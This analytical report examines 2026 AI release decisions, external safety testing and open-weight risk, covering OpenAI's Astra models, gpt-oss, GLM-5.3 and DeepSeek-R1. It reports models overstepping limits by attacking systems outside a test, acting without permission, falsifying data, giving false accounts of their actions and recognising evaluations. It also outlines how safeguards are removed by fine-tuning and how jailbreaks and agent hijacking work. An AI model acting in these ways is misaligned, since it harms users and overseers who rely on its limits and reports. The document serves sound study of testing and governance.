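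Outside testing raised doubts about OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol. AISI, the UK government's testing body, gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software suppliers outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. No real system was involved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks.

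OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face incident, had the opposite result. With their cyber safeguards switched off, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The two tests used different traps, so both results can be right, but they do not support a general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. AISI does not know how much this affected Astra's actions, and if Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use.

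OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card and released the model. The decision was defensible because Astra had improved on many other tests and the company had added safeguards. Still, an unfavourable result from an outside tester did not stop the release.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex for long tasks with little human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

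Internal tests had found three related faults. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, and it tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave false accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor had. Users who delegate a long task depend on the model's account of what it did, so false accounts make the other two faults harder to notice.

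OpenAI's efforts to make the model more useful may have caused some of the problem. Mint reports that OpenAI had been trying to reduce "laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been similarly persistent.

OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither Rai nor Mint names the person or committee responsible or mentions a government order. OpenAI did describe the procedure for the original Astra, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

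InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's report, says that OpenAI expects to use GPT-6.1 Astra as the basis for further training and for later GPT-6 models, and plans to study what caused the faults. The day after the Journal's report, OpenAI held its developer conference and added the Dots agents to its system card. These agents run on the original GPT-6 Astra.

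Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public sign that OpenAI can keep the promise it made after the GPT-4o rollback to block launches over a model's behaviour. The decision was a sacrifice, since the model had a planned launch date and did better than its predecessors at writing and at tasks with many steps. Withholding a flagship would have been a bigger sacrifice, but here customers could still use the original Astra. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after months of incidents, so concern for its reputation may have favoured the same decision.

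### What an outsider could have verified

Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's claims, but they had least to go on for the decision that most clearly stopped a release.

| Claim | Who tested it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Astra reached the Critical cyber level | OpenAI and Irregular | Makers of the affected software can confirm the flaws disclosed to them |
| The public version refuses advanced cyber requests | OpenAI and four private red-teaming organisations | Customers can try such requests, but may lose their accounts |
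| Astra respects limits better than Sol | OpenAI, AISI and Apollo Research | The findings of AISI and Apollo, which partly conflict |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor | OpenAI | Jain's description of the results |

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output referred to being evaluated in about half of its runs. Given this high level of evaluation awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

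The system card gives only a summary of the case for release. The full Safeguards Report is internal, partly because some of its details could help attackers. OpenAI also revised the card after launch. On September 9 it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable, and on September 22 it corrected health scores that a configuration error had distorted. Publishing the corrections was good practice, but outsiders depended on OpenAI to find the error.

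OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July after forecasting that it would take more unauthorised actions than its predecessor, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a similar kind of fault. The press accounts don't include GPT-6.1 Astra's failure rates or the score it needed to reach. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether its faults were more severe or OpenAI had raised its standard after the Hugging Face incident.

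The public also learns mainly about the decisions that a company or its employees choose to disclose. To judge how often test results determine releases, an outsider would need a list of every model that failed an internal test, including those the company released anyway. OpenAI can also change the standard. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to add safeguards, but nothing outside the company would prevent a later revision from weakening them.

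### British testing and the American request

Government testers could reduce this dependence on the developer. AISI, founded in 2023, receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. It publishes findings the companies may not like, as it did with Astra, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or forbid a release.

The United States also relies on voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early August the White House had completed a framework for measuring, before release, how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of June 2 required the framework, but companies can decline to take part.

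In September the two governments' arrangements conflicted. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

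Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Politico described a request, while a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit says the administration told the companies to withhold their models and that US policy required White House approval. AISI had already lost access to at least one model. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

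The American position has some logic, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is a security risk, and a government may want to examine it before sharing it with even a close ally. But if the US review takes too long, AISI may receive the model only after the public does, too late for its findings to affect the launch. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on September 22, two days before Politico's report.

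On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. He confirmed that it was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say which OpenAI or Anthropic models it had received. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

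### The US centre that stopped publishing

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and before that the US AI Safety Institute. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

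In November several outlets reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* carry the same Associated Press story of November 8, so they count as one source.

The Associated Press story gives better support for its claim that the centre stopped publishing than for its claim about the White House. It states the halt as fact and adds that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of AI systems. The claim about the White House comes from two unnamed former officials, who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The halt began before this reported change in supervision. The White House did not answer specific questions about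 the centre, so the reason for the halt remains unknown.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Its acting director also heads its parent institute. The centre may still be testing models, and its private findings could lead a developer to fix something. But unless the centre publishes its results, the public cannot use them to check a company's claims.

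### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, independent testers who would work inside a company instead of receiving a model shortly before launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his company's pledge on September 12 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. There is no public confirmation that any of these evaluators has started work.

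An embedded evaluator with enough access could fill several of the gaps in the Astra cases by reading the full Safeguards Report, seeing the results for models that never reach the public, and checking whether the company changed a threshold after seeing a score. Apollo could do none of this in its three days. How useful an embedded evaluator is would depend on who pays them and whether they may publish a disagreement without the company's approval. If they may not, the public would still have to take the company's word for what the tests found.

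## Testing gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 before their weights were published

OpenAI could limit what customers did with GPT-6 Astra, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and share the result. Testing the model as released therefore covers only one of the versions that people will use. Because the developer can't take the weights back, it also has to estimate before release what others could turn the model into.

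OpenAI made such an estimate in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. A year later, the Chinese company Z.AI gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks. Z.AI did more to release its model in stages, but OpenAI explained its tests in much more detail.

### OpenAI's malicious version of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it and then measured what it could do. They call this method malicious fine-tuning. Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the potential for harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. The researchers argued that the released model was the wrong one to study, because determined attackers can retrain it.

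OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They tested the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, for two kinds of danger, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that further fine-tuning would not bring it much closer.

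The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers normally use reinforcement learning to reward a model for declining such requests, but the researchers rewarded it for complying. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.

OpenAI's researchers then tried to make gpt-oss more capable in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures to which another OpenAI model had added errors. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained the solutions.

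Testing only the released version would have given a misleading result on one biology test, which required long written answers about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

### How the altered model compared

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run more tests.

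| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting real experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
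| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Malicious training made a large difference in biology but hardly any in hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access did not help much either, because the altered model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information by browsing in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. The researchers tried several other ways to improve its score, but none added more than four percentage points.

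An attacker can also run a model many times and keep only a successful attempt. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system probably could not do so unnoticed.

The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. The altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level of its framework. These results were part of the evidence that led OpenAI to publish the weights.

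A result below o3 offers only limited reassurance. METR (2025), the independent testing organisation, described o3 in its review of the study as close to the High threshold, because o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. The altered gpt-oss also scored below the experts on this test, even after training aimed at that skill. OpenAI's judgement therefore depended heavily on one weakness, which later training methods might correct.

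### What the outside reviewers could influence

METR and other reviewers saw the method early enough to suggest changes. OpenAI first gave them a draft of the study and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed.

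The review improved the evidence. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran it on all the models. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test more closely, which made this a more serious attempt to build a dangerous model.

But OpenAI kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to delete a comparison between the draft and the published study, saying the draft was confidential. METR says the deletion did not change its conclusions.

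The remaining disagreement was over METR's request to know which scores would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell which result would have stopped the release of gpt-oss, or how close the model came to it.

### Better methods after release

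The estimate was a worst case only for the methods that OpenAI tried in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and included no real-world zero-day flaws. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing the work among several agents. They did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They ran their tests on a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in ability to the released model.

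METR noticed another gap in OpenAI's threat model. A biology company with more money than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the result, which other people could then alter for harmful purposes. No single attacker would need both the resources and the bad intentions.

A larger problem is that training methods improve while the published weights remain available. GLM-5.3 is evidence of how much this can matter. Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributes all the gains to post-training. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (Z.AI, 2026), reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The number of ExploitGym tasks solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. The company writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

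Anyone making an estimate for GLM-5.2 in June would have had to predict this improvement. An outsider might not have been able to achieve it, since Z.AI had its own data, staff and knowledge of the model. Z.AI also contributed to the improvement by having the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Still, OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss at hacking in 2025 is weak evidence that nobody can do so later.

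### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws. That was just above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, but GLM-5.3 was well behind both at exploiting flaws.

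Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in three stages. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened access more widely, including through its API, and finally it published the weights. Baptista and Chen report that the company planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release.

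On August 18, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the weights were not yet on Hugging Face or ModelScope, a similar Chinese platform. Z.AI published them about two weeks after the announcement, as planned. People had downloaded them 94,403 times by September 2 and 442,064 times by September 8, according to a copy of the model's Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3*, from that day. Some people may have downloaded them many times, but the weights had clearly spread too far for anyone to retrieve.

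The delay gave defenders a head start, which is useful even if the safeguards do not last. Z.AI said that its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. If the affected projects fixed their software before the weights were published, attackers using GLM-5.3 would have fewer flaws to exploit. But Z.AI counted the flaws found, not those corrected, and two weeks is a short time to fix and distribute so much software.

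The effect on the model's safety is harder to judge because the model card contains detailed cyber scores but no refusal rates, no findings from the security partners and no estimate of what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The planned release date also came before the results. Z.AI could presumably have postponed it again, but it did not specify in the model card what finding would have led it to do so.

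The restriction to verified users could work only on Z.AI's own service, because anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face without approval. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.AI's guardrails as temporary and the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require as permanent. Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

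The licence is very permissive, except that businesses that sell access to the model and have revenue above a certain level must pass a security review by Z.AI. The review could improve safeguards at large hosting companies, through which many ordinary users will reach the model. The requirement does not apply to a criminal group that runs the model on its own computers, and such a group might ignore the licence anyway.

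Z.AI also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. People had already used it on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. By September 2, Flash had 441,348 downloads, almost five times as many as the main model, according to noze. A smaller model is probably less dangerous but easier to run, so a developer that delays only the largest version may give the most widely used one less scrutiny.

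### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which uses the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Both organizations knew how the release had worked, but the framework is not an independent assessment of it, because Z.AI helped write the standard applied to its own decision.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

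- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously retrained versions. The developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer may stage the release, limit it to vetted researchers or offer the model through an API while deciding about the weights.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, for example in biological threats or cyberattacks. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

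The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues suggest options such as approved downloads and restricted access for auditors, which preserve some benefits of openness. But these restrictions end when the developer publishes the weights without limits. A staged release can therefore protect the public in its early stages, but full publication requires the same low level of risk as a green-zone release. If a developer learns after full publication that the model belongs in the red zone, it can only warn people, ask platforms to remove copies and help defenders prepare.

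Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. Publishing the weights changes the first two considerably, because anyone from casual users to well-funded teams can get the model and use it where nobody monitors them. One skilled team can create an unsafe version that people without any skill can download.

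Suppose, for illustration, that a model is unacceptable if people can get it to score 70 on a test of dangerous ability. A hosted model capable of scoring 75 might be acceptable if its safeguards keep users below 50. An open-weight model that scores 62 at release would be unacceptable if fine-tuning could raise its score to 72. The developer must therefore set the limit for an open-weight model below 70, and how far below depends on how much other people could improve the model.

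This argument is sound, but it depends on hosted safeguards working. Tse and colleagues admit that the contrast is less clear in practice, because customers have used fine-tuning services to override hosted models' safeguards. They also accept that open weights help society defend itself, so a threshold could rise over time. They give no numbers for how far the threshold should move in either direction, which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

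The argument raises a problem for gpt-oss because, although OpenAI measured the altered version as Tse and colleagues recommend, it compared that version with a level designed for both hosted and open models. In biology, the altered version was close to a model that was itself close to that level. The framework raises a more basic problem for GLM-5.3, because it calls worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning necessary for an open-weight release, and the model card reports no such test.

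The framework leaves out loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human oversight, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 give this reasoning some support because they involved hosted models. But OpenAI could eventually shut its agents down, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or stop an agent running on someone else's computer. The omission may matter more as open-weight models become able to work alone for longer.

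### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. If several free models can already give the same dangerous help, withholding another protects hardly anyone and denies its benefits to everyone else. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer has few meaningful ways to intervene after publishing weights.

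The answer depends on the baseline. Comparing the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals shows how dangerous the altered gpt-oss is, but the public could not download that version of o3. OpenAI used it to approximate what a skilled attacker might get out of the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. A less skilled attacker would gain more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests.

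Another choice may have had the opposite effect, exaggerating how much gpt-oss added. The researchers improved gpt-oss with malicious training but tested the other open-weight models without it, and those models would probably have scored higher after the same training. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline and that developers often struggle to establish one.

GLM-5.3's apparent advantage over existing open-weight models depends on the test. On CyberGym, the open-weight Kimi K3 had already reached 80.0%, and GLM-5.3 scored less than five percentage points higher. On ExploitBench, only GLM-5.3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 40% in Z.AI's comparison, and the last two are hosted models with restrictions on cyber use. GLM-5.3 might therefore give an attacker who wants to run a model privately little extra help in finding flaws but much more in exploiting them.

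Even accurate comparisons can mislead if developers consider only one release at a time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose attackers succeed at a task 10% of the time, and every developer accepts a release that raises this by no more than five percentage points over the best existing open model. After six releases that each add five points, attackers would succeed 40% of the time, although every developer had followed the rule.

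Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their own study and warned that developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing the cumulative trend and adjusting the threshold. Both approaches are better than relying on marginal risk alone. But a company that refuses to publish its weights because total risk is too high will bear the commercial cost, while its competitors can still publish theirs. No single developer controls the total risk, which is a reason for a shared limit.

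A fixed limit on models could also become too strict, because defences can improve as dangers grow. For example, people correct software flaws, and DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues therefore compare the abilities available to attackers with society's resilience at the time of release, though nobody has a reliable way to measure the two on the same scale.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

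Open-weight models are harder to release safely because, at present, attackers can usually remove their safeguards. OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals almost completely. They had more money than most attackers, but they did not need an especially complicated method. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples was enough to undo a model's safety training. An attacker can ask the safe model to write these examples.

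Filters are even weaker once the weights are public, because someone with bad intentions can run the model without them. A filter published alongside the model may still prevent accidents or help honest companies build safer products. Security consultant Jason Baker said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2.

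Some researchers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge after training, but this process, called unlearning, often hides the knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues report that attackers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject. Even if the model had forgotten something, a user could supply the missing information in a prompt.

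Developers can filter the training data by removing hazardous documents before pre-training. The model then never learns their contents, so an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of just restoring old behaviour. In the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. The framework therefore treats filtering as one of the most durable defences.

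OpenAI's data filtering for gpt-oss had less encouraging results. The company filtered out harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and roughly halved several collections of biology data. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss and o4-mini the same training to remove refusals, then compared them. o4-mini was about as capable in general, but its biology data had not been halved. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done noticeably worse at biology, but the two models performed similarly.

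This result is good evidence only that a moderate reduction in biology data may achieve little. It does not refute the studies of stricter filtering, because the remaining half of the collection may repeat much of the knowledge that was removed, and the two models could also have differed in other ways. The comparison also did not measure how much effort an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge.

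Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information it finds through a search tool or receives from the user. This matters for gpt-oss because much of the improvement in its altered version came from training it to browse the web. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which documents produce which abilities, so they cannot be sure what to remove.

Filtering is more promising for narrow biological dangers than for hacking, because the knowledge needed to exploit a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair one. GLM-5.3 improved at both coding and exploitation through the same post-training. Defenders also need most of the skills that attackers use, and a developer that removed everything useful to attackers would probably end up with a poor programming model.

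Other proposals would let developers withhold part of a model or require a special key to run it. Researchers have tested withholding parts only on small models, and nobody has demonstrated keys on a leading model. Until such methods work at full size, a developer should assume that an attacker can get close to the model's full abilities. This assumption matters more as models grow, because evidence suggests that the gap between a model with safeguards and one without them widens with size.

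### What outsiders can test after release

Publishing weights also gives outsiders access that OpenAI did not offer for Astra. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on gpt-oss, correct its mistakes and try newer methods. They do not have to sign a nondisclosure agreement or get the company's approval to publish what they find, whereas METR had to do both for its review.

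GLM models have already received some of this scrutiny. CAISI, the US testing centre since renamed CAISSI, assessed the earlier GLM-5.2 for general abilities, cyber skills, safeguards and resistance to attacks on agents. After Z.AI published GLM-5.3, outside users added benchmark results to the model's page on Hugging Face. One reported that the model had solved 12 of 77 long programming tasks. Results like this can show whether the model performs as well as Z.AI's scores suggest on tests that the company did not choose.

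Direct access to the weights also permits experiments that an API usually does not. Researchers can examine the model's internal activity, alter parts of it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Red teams can attack the model with the same tools as a real attacker. Altering the model gives a better estimate of the most that others could make it do than an ordinary question-and-answer test, which shows only some of its capabilities.

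Openness does not guarantee that anyone will do this work well. Large models are expensive to run, and a volunteer who tests a model's programming may know nothing about biological weapons. Volunteers' results also may not apply to the altered versions that companies build into chatbots.

Public scrutiny mostly begins after the weights are published, which cannot be undone. Developers can get many of the same benefits earlier by giving vetted outsiders the weights before publication, with enough time and money to try malicious fine-tuning themselves. Z.AI's two weeks with security partners could have served this purpose, but it is unclear from the public account of the release whether the partners could alter the model or only use it.

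## DeepSeek-R1 and redis-py as components of other companies' chatbots

Many people use an open-weight model through another company's chatbot or website, without downloading it. That company may have retrained the model, compressed it or added its own filters. The model developer's tests then cover only part of the product, and someone else has to test the rest.

Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, people could choose between the original weights, smaller models trained on R1's outputs and versions that other companies had altered. Earlier, in March 2023, a fault in the open-source library redis-py had exposed some ChatGPT users' data. Programmers traced the fault to its cause and corrected it.

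### Several models under one name

DeepSeek released several models together, each trained differently. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper in Nature, describes the training stages. The first model, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and a fixed format. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1 received more training, including a late stage meant to make it more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek published both models, so anyone could download R1-Zero, which had not gone through that late stage.

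DeepSeek also published distilled models, smaller ones trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They cost less to run, so they suit companies and researchers with limited computing power. But a distilled model has different weights from R1, so a test of how R1 responds to dangerous requests is only weak evidence of how the smaller model will respond.

Some distilled models combine the work of two developers. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, so any tests that Meta ran on Llama came before DeepSeek's training. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* used this model to sort Bengali text into categories, although Guo and colleagues say that R1 is optimised for Chinese and English and may mix languages when people use others. Anyone who adapts a model to a neglected language has to check the result themselves.

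In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so these need testing as well as the model's willingness to discuss the censored subjects. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts whenever the training data, the post-training, the tools or the form of release changes.

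A company can also run the weights unchanged on its own servers and sell access to them. DeepSeek's tests of the weights are more relevant in this case, but only the hosting company can test its own filters, system prompt and settings.

The law assigns some of this responsibility. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that makes smaller changes does not become the provider, even if its chatbot has far more users than the original. Who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes is still unsettled.

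### DeepSeek's weights and DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training stage for harmlessness, but only tests can show whether that training worked. A detailed safety report accompanied the Nature paper, which came out in September 2025, almost eight months after the model's release. The report covers public and in-house tests, several languages, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

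Guo and colleagues rated R1's "inherent" safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When they combined the model with DeepSeek's risk control system, the rating rose to what they call a superior standard. A company that downloads the weights gets the model without that system and needs to build an equivalent itself.

The paper warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans easier to carry out, and that fine-tuning could remove the model's protections. Tse and colleagues cite the paper's peer review as an example of good practice. The review improved the public record, but it could not have influenced the decision to release the weights, which people had been copying since January.

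Outside researchers published results much sooner. Within two weeks of R1's release, a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and all 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025). Other leading models had resisted at least some. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but by the rule of three, R1 would probably have blocked at most about 6% of similar prompts.

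DeepSeek's own service had a separate problem. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet. This could not affect people who ran R1 privately, because their conversations never reached DeepSeek. Securing the database also did not make the weights more resistant to jailbreaks. A company that wants to use R1 therefore has to check which of the reported faults would also affect its own chatbot.

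### The American evaluation of September 2025

CAISI, the US testing centre, published a larger comparison on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests of three DeepSeek models (the original R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks. The American models used for comparison were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

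R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreaking technique it still answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The 8% figure combines hosted models with the open-weight gpt-oss, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from openness.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This matters to a company that builds an email-reading assistant, because an attacker only has to send the assistant a message.

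DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the companies' services. The bias is therefore at least partly in the weights, and a company cannot avoid it just by running R1 on its own servers. The local tests also excluded DeepSeek's risk control system, so the models' poor scores and DeepSeek's claim of a superior standard describe different products and could both be accurate.

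The evaluation had both a political and a technical purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests cannot support that claim about every foreign model. Their main security finding is still credible, because the Cisco team had also found R1 easy to jailbreak and DeepSeek acknowledged the risk.

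### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

By 2026 government testers were paying closer attention to the difference between a model and the service that offers it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It chose a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely, because Z.AI appeared to offer that version to its own users. It checked the set-up by reproducing some of Z.AI's published scores. CAISI warns that testing the model through Z.AI's or another company's service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

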